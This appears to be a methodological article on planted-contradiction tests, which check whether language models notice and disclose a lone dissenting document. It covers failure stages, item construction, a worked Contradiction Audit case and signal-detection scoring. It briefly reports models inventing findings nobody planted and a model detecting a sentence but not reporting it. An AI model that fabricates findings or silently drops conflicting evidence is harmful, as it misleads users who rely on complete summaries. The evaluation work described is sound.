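# Planted-contradiction tests for multi-document language-model synthesis

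## What a planted-contradiction test measures

A planted-contradiction test checks how a language model handles one piece of evidence that disagrees with the rest of its sources. The tester takes a large collection of documents, inserts a document, sentence or number that contradicts something else in it, and asks the model for an answer or a report. Then the tester looks for the inserted item in the output.

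Suppose a collection holds 201 reports on trials of a drug. In 200 of them, the authors conclude that the drug is safe. In the other, an auditor finds that staff miscoded serious adverse events in the main trial as milder ones. A user asks a model to summarize the safety evidence, and it writes four clear paragraphs. It states that patients on the drug had no more serious adverse events than patients on placebo, and cites three reports whose authors found this. The patient numbers, the list of common side effects and the citations are all correct, but the summary doesn't mention the auditor's report.

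An editor checking this summary line by line will find nothing to correct, because every line matches its source and the fault is an omission. Automatic checks can miss it in the same way. FActScore, a 2023 metric, splits an answer into small factual claims and calculates the share that the source documents support. In practice, one supporting document is enough. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, describe a response in which four of the six claims had contradicting documents as well as supporting ones. FActScore would still give that response a perfect 1.0. In September 2025, they also asked Perplexity, a search-based answer engine, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It retrieved several reliable documents with differing views and answered yes, vaccination is strongly recommended, without mentioning allergies or other medical reasons against it.

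### The terms

If a tester wrote the auditor's report and added it to the collection, it is a *planted contradiction*. It is also a *decisive item*, because anyone who took it into account would have to change the conclusion. Many planted contradictions are not decisive. For example, adding a document with a conflicting start date for one of the trials would not change the conclusion about safety.

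The *haystack* is the large body of text that the model receives, and the *needle* is the short statement that the tester inserts into it. Both terms come from the test that preceded this one.

Testers can measure the *retention rate*, which is the share of runs in which the planted item's content appears anywhere in the output. They can also measure the *disclosure rate*, which is the share of runs in which the model states that its sources conflict. Disclosure is the stricter measure. For example, a run counts towards retention but not disclosure if the model mentions, in a paragraph on methods, that an auditor reviewed the coding of adverse events and found errors, but does not say that this finding undercuts the other reports.

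Neither rate means much without a *clean control*, which is the same collection minus the planted item (here, the 200 reports alone). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean controls in which the model reports a contradiction that is not there. A model that ended every summary with a warning about conflicting evidence would have a high disclosure rate but be useless, and only the controls would reveal this. The controls also show whether the model can summarise 200 reports that agree. If it cannot, the tester can learn very little from its failure to mention the 201st.

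### How a model gets through 201 reports

In *single-pass synthesis*, one model instance reads the whole collection at once and writes the output. The collection must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) note in *Summary of a Haystack* that earlier systems could take in only 512 or 1,024 tokens, while the models of 2024 could take in hundreds of thousands or even millions. At 5,000 tokens each, the 201 drug reports total about a million tokens.

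In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search step selects passages from the collection, and the model answers from those passages alone instead of reading every document. Laban and colleagues compared RAG with full reading on collections of about 100 documents. They scored separately whether a summary covered the expected points and whether it cited the right documents for them. RAG systems typically had better citations but worse coverage. So good citations don't show that a summary is complete, and a system can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

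In *hierarchical synthesis*, the system summarises parts of the collection separately and then merges the summaries, in one or more layers. With twenty groups of about ten reports each, only one of the twenty partial summaries can carry the auditor's finding, and the merging step then receives nineteen summaries that agree and one that does not. Some systems spread the groups over several *workers*, which are model instances that each receive only part of the collection and return a partial result. This adds a further complication, because no worker sees both the auditor's report and most of the reports that it contradicts.

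### From the needle to the contradiction

The method began with a simpler test in November 2023. In *Needle In A Haystack*, Kamradt (2023) placed a random fact in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it, then repeated the test with the fact at different depths and the text at different lengths. The long text, or haystack, was a set of Paul Graham's essays about startups. The planted fact, or needle, was a statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and the question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"

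His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, give the results. He tested GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Its recall began to decline in the longer texts when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way down. He tested Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and its accuracy fell as the text got longer.

The test soon stopped distinguishing between models. Laban and colleagues noted in 2024 that several leading models had near-perfect scores. *Context Rot*, a research page from the database company Chroma, warns against reading too much into such scores because finding a known sentence in unrelated text is a simple retrieval task, and the models Chroma tested became less reliable on other tasks as the input grew.

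A planted-contradiction test uses Kamradt's set-up but asks a different kind of question. Kamradt asked for the needle directly, so the question indicated what kind of sentence to look for. The essays contained no competing answer, and a miss showed up as a wrong answer. In the drug case, the user asks about safety, and there is usually no warning that anything conflicts. Because 200 reports supply a good answer, a summary that misses the contradiction still looks competent.

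Whether the prompt warns the model about contradictions matters when comparing results. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026), which puts conflicting needles into news articles, separates "mundane" tasks, such as looking up a name, from prompts that tell the model to look for contradictions. Models generally find a larger share of the contradictions when the prompt asks for them. An experiment with such a prompt measures what a model can detect, which is probably more than a user will get from an ordinary request.

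### Five places to lose it

Between the collection and the conclusion, the auditor's report can drop out at any of five stages.

1. **It is not retrieved.** The search step passes over the report, and the model never sees it. This can happen only where there is a search step, so single-pass synthesis is exempt.
2. **It is not noticed.** The text reaches the model, but the model does not pick out the finding or does not connect it with the reports that it contradicts.
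3. **It is noticed and not reported.** The model registers the finding and leaves it out of the answer, perhaps because one odd document seems too thin a basis for a claim.
4. **It is dropped in a merge.** One partial summary contains the finding, and the instance that combines the summaries leaves it out. This stage belongs to hierarchical synthesis and to systems with several workers.
5. **It is reported without affecting the conclusion.** The final text has a sentence about an audit that questioned the coding of events in the main trial, and two lines later the model concludes that the drug is safe.

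A model can miss most of the planted material even when it is told to look for it. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find absurd phrases, such as "dolphin choir", planted in documents. Given a large batch of documents, the model found 4 of 144. It also returned fluent, well-organised findings about phrases that nobody had planted, including "flying pancake" and "quantum-powered toaster". For one document that contained "volcano dance", it reported "disco dance" in the right place. The planted phrases were contaminants, not contradictions, so the numbers do not carry over to the drug case. But a tester who counted the findings without checking them against the planted phrases would have thought the model was doing well.

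Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* (December 2023) provides the best early evidence that a model can find a sentence and still not report it. It was a reply to Kamradt's results, in which Claude 2.1 had often answered his question by stating that the essays gave no definitive answer. Anthropic's staff added a line to a US appropriations bill declaring 23 May "National Needle Hunting Day". The model detected the line but was reluctant to claim that the holiday was real. The staff then reran Kamradt's test with the same haystack and needle, but began the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The score rose from 27% to 98%, so most of the original failures cannot have come from an inability to find the sentence. When the question concerned a sentence that Graham himself had written, the model answered correctly without the added words,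 wherever the essay appeared in the context. Anthropic attributed the original failures to training against unsupported claims, which it said had made the model less likely to answer from a sentence that looked out of place. This is a company's account of its own product, and Claude 2.1 is long out of date, but the experiment separates finding from reporting more cleanly than most.

A model that hesitates to build an answer on one out-of-place sentence will make fewer mistakes when the sentence is junk, but it may also discount useful evidence that looks out of place, such as the auditor's report.

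Losses compound across the stages. If the item has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first four stages, given that it survived the one before, it reaches the output in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of runs. If it then has a 90% chance of affecting the conclusion, it does so in about 59% of runs. The 90% is illustrative, and real rates will differ between stages, but a system can be fairly good at every stage and still fail to use a decisive item in about four runs out of ten.

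A tester cannot tell from the final text alone which of the first four stages lost the item, because it is missing in every case. To find out, the tester needs the list of retrieved passages and the partial summaries, or can ask the model directly afterwards about the missing document. A failure at the fifth stage can still pass the checks for retention and disclosure. For example, the model may mention the audit and state that it conflicts with the other reports, but then declare the drug safe. For a decisive item, the tester therefore has to check the conclusion as well.

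### True and false dissenters

The auditor has been right so far, but he could also be mistaken or have made the whole thing up. A *true lone dissenter* is the one document that correctly contradicts the rest of the collection, while a *false lone dissenter* contradicts the rest but is mistaken or fabricated. A careful summary would mention the conflict in both cases, but only a true dissenter should overturn the majority.

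Judging by how testers build them, most published tests plant items that are false or have no correct answer, though there seems to be no count. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) prompts a model to act as a "data fabrication expert" and write deceptive passages that alter numbers, dates or names in the correct ones. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) classifies its generated counter-evidence as misinformation. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a model picks an important sentence in a business document and writes a flat contradiction of it, without softeners such as "however" or "may". In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), GPT-5.6 rewrites one of two passages on the same subject so that the two cannot both be true, and the altered passage departs from the original documentation. Östling and Kurfalı invent both sides of the contradiction.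 Their needles give two surnames for the lead vocalist of a band that does not exist, so neither is right.

A tester who starts with accurate documents and corrupts one knows which version is true. But if the odd document is always the false one and the score depends on the final answer, a model can get full marks by ignoring any document that disagrees with the rest. That model would also ignore an auditor's report that correctly contradicted the other documents. When the documents use invented names, there is no right answer to score, so the test measures whether the model discloses the contradiction.

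True dissenters exist, and one is close to the invented case. Study 329 compared the antidepressant paroxetine with imipramine and placebo in 275 adolescents, and its 2001 publication implied that paroxetine was safe and effective for them. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they had access to the original case report forms for 34% of the participants and reclassified adverse events they judged miscoded, moving some cases from "mood lability" to the more serious "suicidality". They concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety. They were not entirely alone, since New York's attorney general had already sued the manufacturer in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting trial data.

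Other antidepressant trials had similar problems. *Duty to Warn* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found events labeled "emotional lability" and "worsening depression" that the accompanying narratives clearly described as suicide attempts. It also cites Hughes and colleagues, who found that, in 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs, 62.3% of the deaths in the manufacturers' online registries were missing from the journal articles. Articles that agree with one another are weak evidence if they all omit the same data, but a model that weighs documents by number will treat them as strong evidence.

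Tests can use real errors. *When Auditors Fabricate* cites Son and colleagues (2025), who used 83 published papers with errors serious enough to have led to an erratum or a retraction. No frontier model of the time found more than 21.1% of the errors. That test asked models to find errors in papers, though, rather than to weigh one document against 200. Famous cases are also hard to use because a model may know about them, as with Study 329, from its training data, so a correct summary would not show how it read the collection. A tester could avoid this by inventing a drug and writing 200 reports that all repeat the same miscoded data, along with one accurate document that contradicts them.

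## How the collection and the planted item are built

To build a planted-contradiction test, a tester chooses a collection, sets the question, writes the contradicting item, checks it, places it in the collection and makes the clean control. The drug-safety case illustrates these steps with tarvexin, an invented drug for high blood pressure. In its main trial, 600 adults took tarvexin and another 600 took a placebo.

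### The collection and the question

If the tester invents the drug, all 200 reports about it have to be written too. The reports have to agree on doses, dates and patient numbers, so the tester might draw up a fact sheet and have a model write each report from it. The results can read like imitations. For *LegalWiz*, a model wrote 50 legal documents about a fictional aerospace company, Aerodyne Systems. Human raters gave the documents an average of 4.2 out of 5 for fluency but only 3.5 for legitimacy.

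Real documents are cheaper and more natural, but the model may have seen them in training, and they contain contradictions of their own. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and searched the rest of it for conflicts. They confirmed by hand that 23 of them (3.3%) contradicted another statement, and their search probably missed some. If the 200 drug reports contained 50 facts each, even a tenth of that rate would leave about 33 conflicting facts unknown to the tester. A model that reported one of these would be right, but the tester would count it as a false alarm.

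Peer-reviewed documents are less likely to contain a serious error already, and recent ones are less likely to have been memorised by the model. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025 and that were first posted after January of that year. Memorisation was still possible, since one of the five models they tested had a training cutoff of March 2025.

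The tester should choose the question before writing the item, because the question determines whether the item is decisive. In this example, the question is "Is tarvexin safe for adults with high blood pressure?" The tester also writes down the correct answer with and without the item. According to the 200 reports, 18 patients on tarvexin and 17 on placebo had a serious adverse event, so the drug looks safe. If the auditor is right, 41 patients on tarvexin had one, more than twice the number on placebo.

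### Writing the item

The tester can edit an existing document or insert a new one. An edit might change "18 patients" to "41 patients" in one of the 200 reports. This barely changes the length of the collection, and the original passage can go into the clean control. But one report with 41 where the other 199 have 18 looks like a typing error, and a model could reasonably ignore it. If the lone dissenting document is meant to be correct, the tester has to give readers a reason to believe it. That usually takes a new document, such as an auditor's report explaining that staff recorded the hospital admissions of 23 patients as "dizziness" or "fatigue".

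A new document gives the tester more control over the source. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, uses synthetic documents with preset levels of relevance, trustworthiness and factual accuracy. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed least about factual accuracy, because a document can be partly correct. The auditor's report has the same weakness, because if the model that writes it also gets the trial's start date wrong, the tester has unintentionally planted a second contradiction.

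The item can state the conflict outright or leave the reader to infer it. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, built sets of three documents in which no two conflict but the three cannot all be true. In their example, the Smiths always holiday somewhere tropical in winter, they go skiing every winter, and they take only one holiday a year. For tarvexin, the trial report could give 18 patients with serious adverse events, a hospital log could list 41 tarvexin patients admitted during the trial, and the protocol could count every admission as a serious adverse event. An implied conflict is probably closer to what a careful analyst has to catch, but a failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have overlooked the log or may have read it and failed to make the inference.

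The tester also has to decide how many documents the item contradicts. With one document on each side, there is no majority for the model to follow, so the tester learns little about how it handles a lone dissenting document. Adding agreeing documents creates a majority but also gives the model more to read, so if disclosure drops when the tester goes from 10 agreeing reports to 200, either the larger majority or the extra length could be responsible. To separate the two, the tester can run a third version with 10 agreeing reports on tarvexin and 190 reports on unrelated drugs.

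### Checking the item

Before using the item, the tester should confirm that:

- both statements concern the same entity, time and scope;
- they cannot both be true;
- the item changes the correct answer to the question (if it is meant to be decisive);
- nothing in its style gives it away;
- a competent reader who receives only the two passages sees the conflict.

Suppose the tester plants a report of a second trial, in which 41 of 600 patients on tarvexin had a serious adverse event, against 17 of 600 on placebo. These numbers clash with those in the other reports, but the item fails because both results can be true. The patients in the second trial were over 75 and had kidney disease, while the main trial enrolled only adults under 65 with healthy kidneys. A model might write that tarvexin appears safe in younger adults but caused more serious events in older patients with kidney disease.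 That would be a good answer, but a tester looking for a statement that the sources conflict would mark it as a failure. The item may still change the answer to the safety question, so it can pass the third check while failing the first two. The tester could repair it by making it a report on the same patients as in the main trial.

Automatic detectors make this kind of mistake too. Semnani and colleagues found that their systems flagged facts as conflicting when they came from different periods or concerned different people or places with the same name. A tester who uses a model to confirm that two statements conflict should also check their scope by hand.

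Some testers use several filters to check that two statements conflict. *ContraVis* (2026), which covers legal contracts, combines a fluency test with a score from a model trained to recognise contradictions, and experts then review the results. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), also on contracts, has a model judge whether each edit is significant, directly contradicts the other text and fits the surrounding document. Such filters tend to favour obvious contradictions over subtle ones.

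Whether the planted item changes the answer depends on which claim it contradicts. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first had a model contradict random sentences in research papers. Some of these sentences were claims in the abstract, and others were minor implementation details. They then had a model map each paper as a graph of linked claims, evidence and methods, and planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Automated reviewers generally caught fewer of the contradictions that were farther from the main claims. In a graph of the tarvexin reports, the count of serious events would be close to the main claim, and the colour of the tablets would be far from it.

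A model may spot a planted item by its style alone. One planted document in the dataset of Gokul and colleagues begins by stating that Apple Remote Desktop "is not a Macintosh application produced by Apple Inc." Few people would write a document to deny that. *LegalWiz* screens for awkward edits using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It regenerates a document if planting a contradiction of another document raises its perplexity by more than 7.5%. This catches clumsy wording but not an odd format. If the auditor's report is the only audit in the collection, it will stand out however well it is written, so the tester might add a few clean audits of other trials.

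Testers can also check whether a simple program can find the planted items from surface features. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of fabricated citations, includes a classifier that sees only the title length, the number of authors and the year. This classifier beat always guessing the more common label by only 4.6 percentage points.

The check with a competent reader is the easiest to skip, and its results can raise doubts about the planted items. Gokul and colleagues gave two annotators 140 examples that supposedly contained a contradiction. The annotators marked 84 of the 100 direct ones as contradictory, but only 17 of the 40 that required three documents. The researchers took the misses as evidence of subtlety, and when they reread the 16 missed direct examples, they judged them all to be contradictory. But some of the three-document items may be faulty. In one published example, the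 first two documents are identical descriptions of an artist, and the third describes him as devoted to a single pursuit, which doesn't conflict with the others. A model that answered "no contradiction" would be correct, although the example may contain a printing error.

Human reviewers of the *LegalWiz* documents noticed the planted contradiction in only 43% of cases. This low rate is less worrying than it seems, because they were reading whole documents and a reader can miss a genuine conflict in a long text. The tester should therefore show reviewers the two passages side by side.

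Someone should also read a sample of the finished items. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes an apparent language bias in models that judged pairs of answers, one correct and one with errors that a model had written. The effect survived replication and a large sample, but it came from a fault in generating the wrong answers, which the researchers discovered only by reading the raw text. When a program instead made small edits to correct answers, comparing the edited answers with the originals caught a similar fault every time.

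Xi and colleagues filtered for difficulty by discarding any error that the model which had inserted it could find again in the edited paper. After all the filters up to that point, 39% of the errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those inserted by GPT 5 remained. Having two or more annotators check every error would be expensive at that scale, so the researchers checked a sample of 118 by hand. They judged 90% of the Gemini errors and 97% of the GPT 5 errors to be valid. The best model then found 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. That score is low partly because the filter had already removed the errors that a strong model could find.

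### Placing it and making the control

The planted item's position can affect the result, so the tester should vary it. Gokul and colleagues placed conflicting documents close together in some runs and far apart in others. For tarvexin, the tester could put the auditor's report at five different positions in the collection and shuffle the other 200 reports several times, using the same orders for the clean control.

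Removing the planted item gives the clean control, but showing that the control contains no contradictions is much harder. A collection of 201 documents has 20,100 possible pairs and 1,333,300 possible groups of three, far too many to check by hand. The fact sheet helps because a program can compare every number in the reports with it. Gokul and colleagues included 700 examples without a planted contradiction among their 1,867.

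### A worked case: Contradiction Audit

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, published in October 2026, describes an automated version of this procedure in detail. The researchers, from Meta, Harvard and other institutions, wanted to test a system in which many model instances work on one task. They needed a task that would stay hard as the number of instances grew, so they built Contradiction Audit.

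They began with documentation from 16 open-source software projects, including CPython and the Linux kernel. They left out changelogs, release notes and other files that disagree with the rest by design, and split the remaining 12,240 files into 31,250 snippets of about 1,024 tokens each. They then planted contradictions in five steps:

1. A program looks for pairs of snippets that share at least two rare terms, meaning terms that each occur in at most eight snippets of that project's documentation. Two random snippets almost never discuss the same thing.
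2. GPT-5.6 reads both snippets in their full files and names up to three subjects that are central to both. If there are none, it skips the pair.
3. GPT-5.6 rewrites the prose of one snippet so that it cannot be true together with the other. It must leave code, tables, lists and headings alone.
4. A program rejects the edit if it changes more than 30% of the snippet, touches more than eight separate places or alters only the formatting. Every edited sentence must also be unique in the project's documentation.
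5. Four GPT-5.6 judges check that the snippet reads naturally, does not contradict itself and truly conflicts with its partner. They also check that a model could not find the error from memory. All four must accept it.

The process stops when a project has twenty contradictions, ten within a single file and ten across files.

One of the edits handles scope well. One tutorial for Ray Serve, a tool for running models, sets the minimum number of running copies to 0, and another sets it to 1. These settings don't conflict, because they belong to different applications. But the second tutorial was edited to say that the minimum is 1 because Ray Serve cannot go down to 0. This is a claim about the tool itself, and it cannot be true if the first tutorial works.

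In another, weaker edit, Python's `atan2` function returns an angle in degrees, while a different passage in the same file gives the result in radians. A model that knows Python could spot the error without seeing the other passage, so the judges should have rejected the edit. The same model wrote and judged the edits, so it may have overlooked the same problems both times, and the researchers describe no human check.

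To make the task harder, they added unrelated snippets while keeping the twenty contradictions fixed. The harder of the two main versions has 320 snippets, or roughly 330,000 tokens, and one snippet in eight still belongs to a planted pair. Planted material is therefore far denser than one auditor's report among 201, and each planted snippet contradicts one chosen partner instead of a large majority. The prompt tells the model to look for contradictions, so the test measures only detection.

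A single instance of Claude-5-Sonnet, using the new system alone, found 10.6% of the contradictions in the harder version. Eight instances, which shared a searchable store of short notes on what each had read, found 57.5%. In one run on the Docker documentation, an instance noted at step 2 that an installer had shrunk from 960 MB to 400 MB. At step 218, another instance read an edited snippet that gave the new size as 720 MB, searched the notes and found the earlier figure. A single instance working alone missed this contradiction.

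Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, worked on 160 snippets. Its score rose from 4.1% with one instance to 29.4% with sixteen and 50.9% with 128. Its score never exceeded 7% in two rival systems, which put the group's output into every instance's context. The search ranked notes higher if other instances had cited them, and without this preference the score for eight instances fell from 23.1% to 9.7%.

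The scoring is lenient because it counts a contradiction as found if any reported pair includes the edited snippet, even with the wrong partner, and it doesn't penalize wrong reports. Since the score pools the reports of all instances, adding instances would tend to raise it even if they never communicated. Scores did rise as independent instances were added, but they stayed below those of groups that shared notes. Four instances of Qwen scored only slightly higher with shared notes (10.0%) than without (8.1%). The researchers report no run on the unedited documentation, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

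### Do planted contradictions resemble real ones?

Real contradictions differ in kind from the ones testers often write. In the Wikipedia contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, 54.7% were numerical, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. Only 14.8% were of the kinds testers often write, which are plain negations and conflicting answers to a question that has only one. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) contains 384 real inconsistencies from machine-learning papers, and the most common were mismatches between a figure and the text or within a figure, which a test made only of prose cannot include. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) compares real retrieved passages with two synthetic datasets and finds that the synthetic ones exaggerate features that are rare in real text, which inflates measures of how much models use what they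 retrieve.

Planted faults can still look convincing. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of missing details in research plans, raters who did not know which gaps were real judged 91% of the synthetic gaps plausible, against 93% of the real ones. Teo and colleagues' raters were less impressed with planted contradictions. They found that 34% of 50 examples did not flow from one sentence to the next, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written.

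It is unclear whether planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones. The review system that Teo and colleagues built caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in a paper's main claims. On papers that their authors withdrew because of real errors, it caught 26% by a lenient standard and 16% by a strict one. But the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers, so the difference in subject may explain part of the lower rate.

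*DataTrace* (2026), which tests whether models can trace faults in data pipelines, found the opposite. GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones, and GPT-5 mini 19% and 45%. GPT-4o mini did about equally badly on both. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which is some reason to trust planted faults for ranking models, but there were only ten real incidents, and their faults were of different types from the planted ones. If a model disclosed the planted tarvexin audit in 60% of runs, a tester could not conclude that it would disclose a real audit at a similar rate.

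## How outputs are scored

Besides retention and disclosure, the tester should check whether the model's report on tarvexin credits the auditor's finding to the right document (*attribution*) and whether its answer to the safety question changes as it should (*conclusion*).

Published scores often do not distinguish between these four outcomes. Zhao (2026) reviewed evaluations of RAG systems in health care and found that definitions remain inconsistent. A score for "handling conflicts" might therefore measure retention in one paper and disclosure in another.

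Here is a report that passes on retention and fails on disclosure:

> The main trial compared tarvexin with a placebo in 1,200 adults with high blood pressure. Eighteen patients on tarvexin and 17 on placebo had a serious adverse event. An independent audit found that staff had recorded 23 hospital admissions as "dizziness" or "fatigue". The most common side effects were headache and dry mouth. Tarvexin appears safe for adults with high blood pressure.

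The auditor's finding is there, with the correct source. But nothing in the report tells the reader that the audit undermines the figure of 18, and the conclusion is the one that the other 200 reports would support on their own. Other wordings give other combinations:

| Wording | Retention | Disclosure | Attribution | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sample report above | Yes | No | Yes | No |
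| "Sources disagree on whether 18 or 41 patients on tarvexin had a serious adverse event. Tarvexin appears safe." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The trial reports give 18 patients, but an audit of the same trial gives 41. Tarvexin appears safe." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Serious adverse events occurred in 41 patients on tarvexin and 17 on placebo, so tarvexin appears unsafe." | Yes | No | No | Yes |

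The last wording gives the right answer but omits the 200 reports that contradict it, so a reader can't judge how secure the answer is. If the tester had made the audit false, the third wording would be close to ideal, although it should also explain why the audit is wrong.

To score the conclusion, the tester needs to know what the model would have concluded without the item and with the other documents in the same order. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six models a correct and a contradictory document on the same biomedical question, in both orders. Reversing the order changed some answers. A tester who reshuffled the tarvexin reports while adding the audit could mistake an effect of order for an effect of the audit.

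### Counting false alarms

A disclosure rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate from the clean controls. A single accuracy figure for planted and clean runs can't replace the two rates, because it depends on how many runs of each kind there are. *GeoContext* (2026), a test of how models check claims about location, points out that a model which always answers "no" is right in every trial where "no" is the correct answer. Similarly, a model that never mentions a conflict would be 95% accurate on 20 planted runs and 380 clean ones, but 50% accurate on 200 of each.

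Signal-detection theory separates a model's ability to tell planted collections from clean ones from its willingness to report a conflict. The theory assumes that each collection provides some amount of evidence of a conflict, and that the model reports one when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence in planted collections and in clean ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

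d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate (here, the disclosure rate in planted runs), and F is the false-alarm rate in clean runs. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A share of 50% gives 0, and smaller shares give negative numbers.

Suppose a model discloses a conflict in 70 of 200 planted runs and raises a false alarm in 10 of 200 clean runs. Then H is 0.35 and F is 0.05, so z(H) is about −0.385 and z(F) is about −1.645. The sensitivity d′ is z(H) − z(F), or about 1.26, and the criterion c is −(z(H) + z(F))/2, or about 1.02. A d′ of 0 would mean that the model did not distinguish planted collections from clean ones. The positive c means that the model is biased toward not reporting a conflict.

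A second model discloses a conflict in 140 of the 200 planted runs but also raises 46 false alarms in the clean runs. Its disclosure rate is twice the first model's, but its d′ is also about 1.26, so it is no better at recognising contradictions. Its c is lower, at about 0.11, which means it warns more readily. A change of prompt could have the same effect on a single model, and a tester who compared only disclosure rates would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

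The value of the extra warnings depends on how common contradictions are. If 20 out of every 1,000 real collections contained one, the first model would give 7 correct warnings and 49 false ones. The second would give 14 correct warnings and about 225 false ones, and users would probably stop reading its warnings.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that hit rates alone can be misleading. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation either met all the requirements or broke one, and the evidence of the violation was always visible. The models rejected more than 99% of the bad recommendations. But as the assistant's account of its own checks became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96%, which a test with only bad recommendations would have missed.

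The same researchers also recorded "right-reason hits", in which the model named the requirement that the recommendation broke. These made up 98% of the hits. A planted-contradiction test needs the same check, because a model could miss the audit and warn about two conflicting dates instead. To calculate d′, the tester should count any stated conflict in both planted and clean runs, then report separately how often the model named the planted one.

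The formulas fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of runs, as in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges damage to buildings. This makes the result depend on the number of runs. With 70 disclosures in 200 planted runs and no false alarms in 200 clean ones, d′ is about 2.4. With 14 disclosures in 40 planted runs and no false alarms in 40 clean ones, the observed rates are the same, but d′ is about 1.9.

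In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models remember where information came from, all the models had hit rates close to 1, so differences in d′ between them reflected only their false alarms. The formulas for d′ and c also assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in planted and clean collections, which may not hold for model outputs. Testers should therefore publish H and F along with d′ and c.

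### How many runs

If a model doesn't disclose the audit in any of 40 runs, its true disclosure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 40 misses in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper limit and gives 7.5% here.

Many papers use the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that still works when the count is small or zero. For 0 out of 40, its 95% upper limit is 8.8%. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), which tests whether models recommend fake brands planted in web pages, includes a clean control with the original pages. The 12 models named no fake brand in 275 pooled trials, which gives an upper limit of 1.38%. Another control, with no web pages, had only 55 trials for each of the six closed models, and the upper limits for individual models ranged from 6.5% to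 9.6%. The interval for pooled trials can therefore be much narrower than the interval for any one model.

All of this assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on the same planted item are not independent. Suppose the 40 runs consist of ten runs on each of four items. If the model discloses each item either every time or never, the tester has made only four observations. Zero out of four is consistent with a true rate as high as about 53%.

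Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per item and ρ measures how alike the results for one item are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The 70 disclosures in 200 planted runs might come from ten items with 20 runs each. If ρ were 0.5, the 200 runs would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the disclosure rate would be about 18% to 57% instead of 29% to 42%. Running the same items more often would add little, so most further improvement would come from writing new ones.

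Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgments from only 19 tasks, and they rightly grouped the judgments by task in their statistical tests. The observations in *When Auditors Fabricate* are also not independent, though this is less obvious. The phrase "dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored documents, so a model that recognised it once had a good chance of recognising it again. The samples were also small. The model found 3 of 6 planted errors in single documents, which gives a Wilson interval of 19% to 81%. That is too wide to tell whether the model did better on single documents than on small batches.

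Clean runs also need to use different collections of reports. Shuffling the same 200 reports 200 times measures how often the model raises a false alarm about those reports, but another collection might contain something the model misreads far more often.

### String matching, model judges and human readers

String matching is the easiest way to score an output. A program searches the report for "41" or "audit" and gives the same result every time. But it would wrongly accept "41 hospitals took part" and miss "more than twice as many patients". It suits retention best, especially when the planted item contains an unusual name or phrase. It is of little use for disclosure, because a program that searched for "audit" and "23" would pass the sample report, which contains both.

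*When Auditors Fabricate* combined exact and approximate matching with manual checks where the page or type of error did not agree with the answer key. Matching could confirm that a reported phrase was in the key, but it could not determine how to score phrases that were not. In one document, the model reported six errors that nobody had planted, and the researchers did not establish whether these were inventions or real defects. They cite Lovering and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the unplanted errors their own models flagged and judged most of them genuine. Someone therefore has to read the apparent false alarms before counting them as false.

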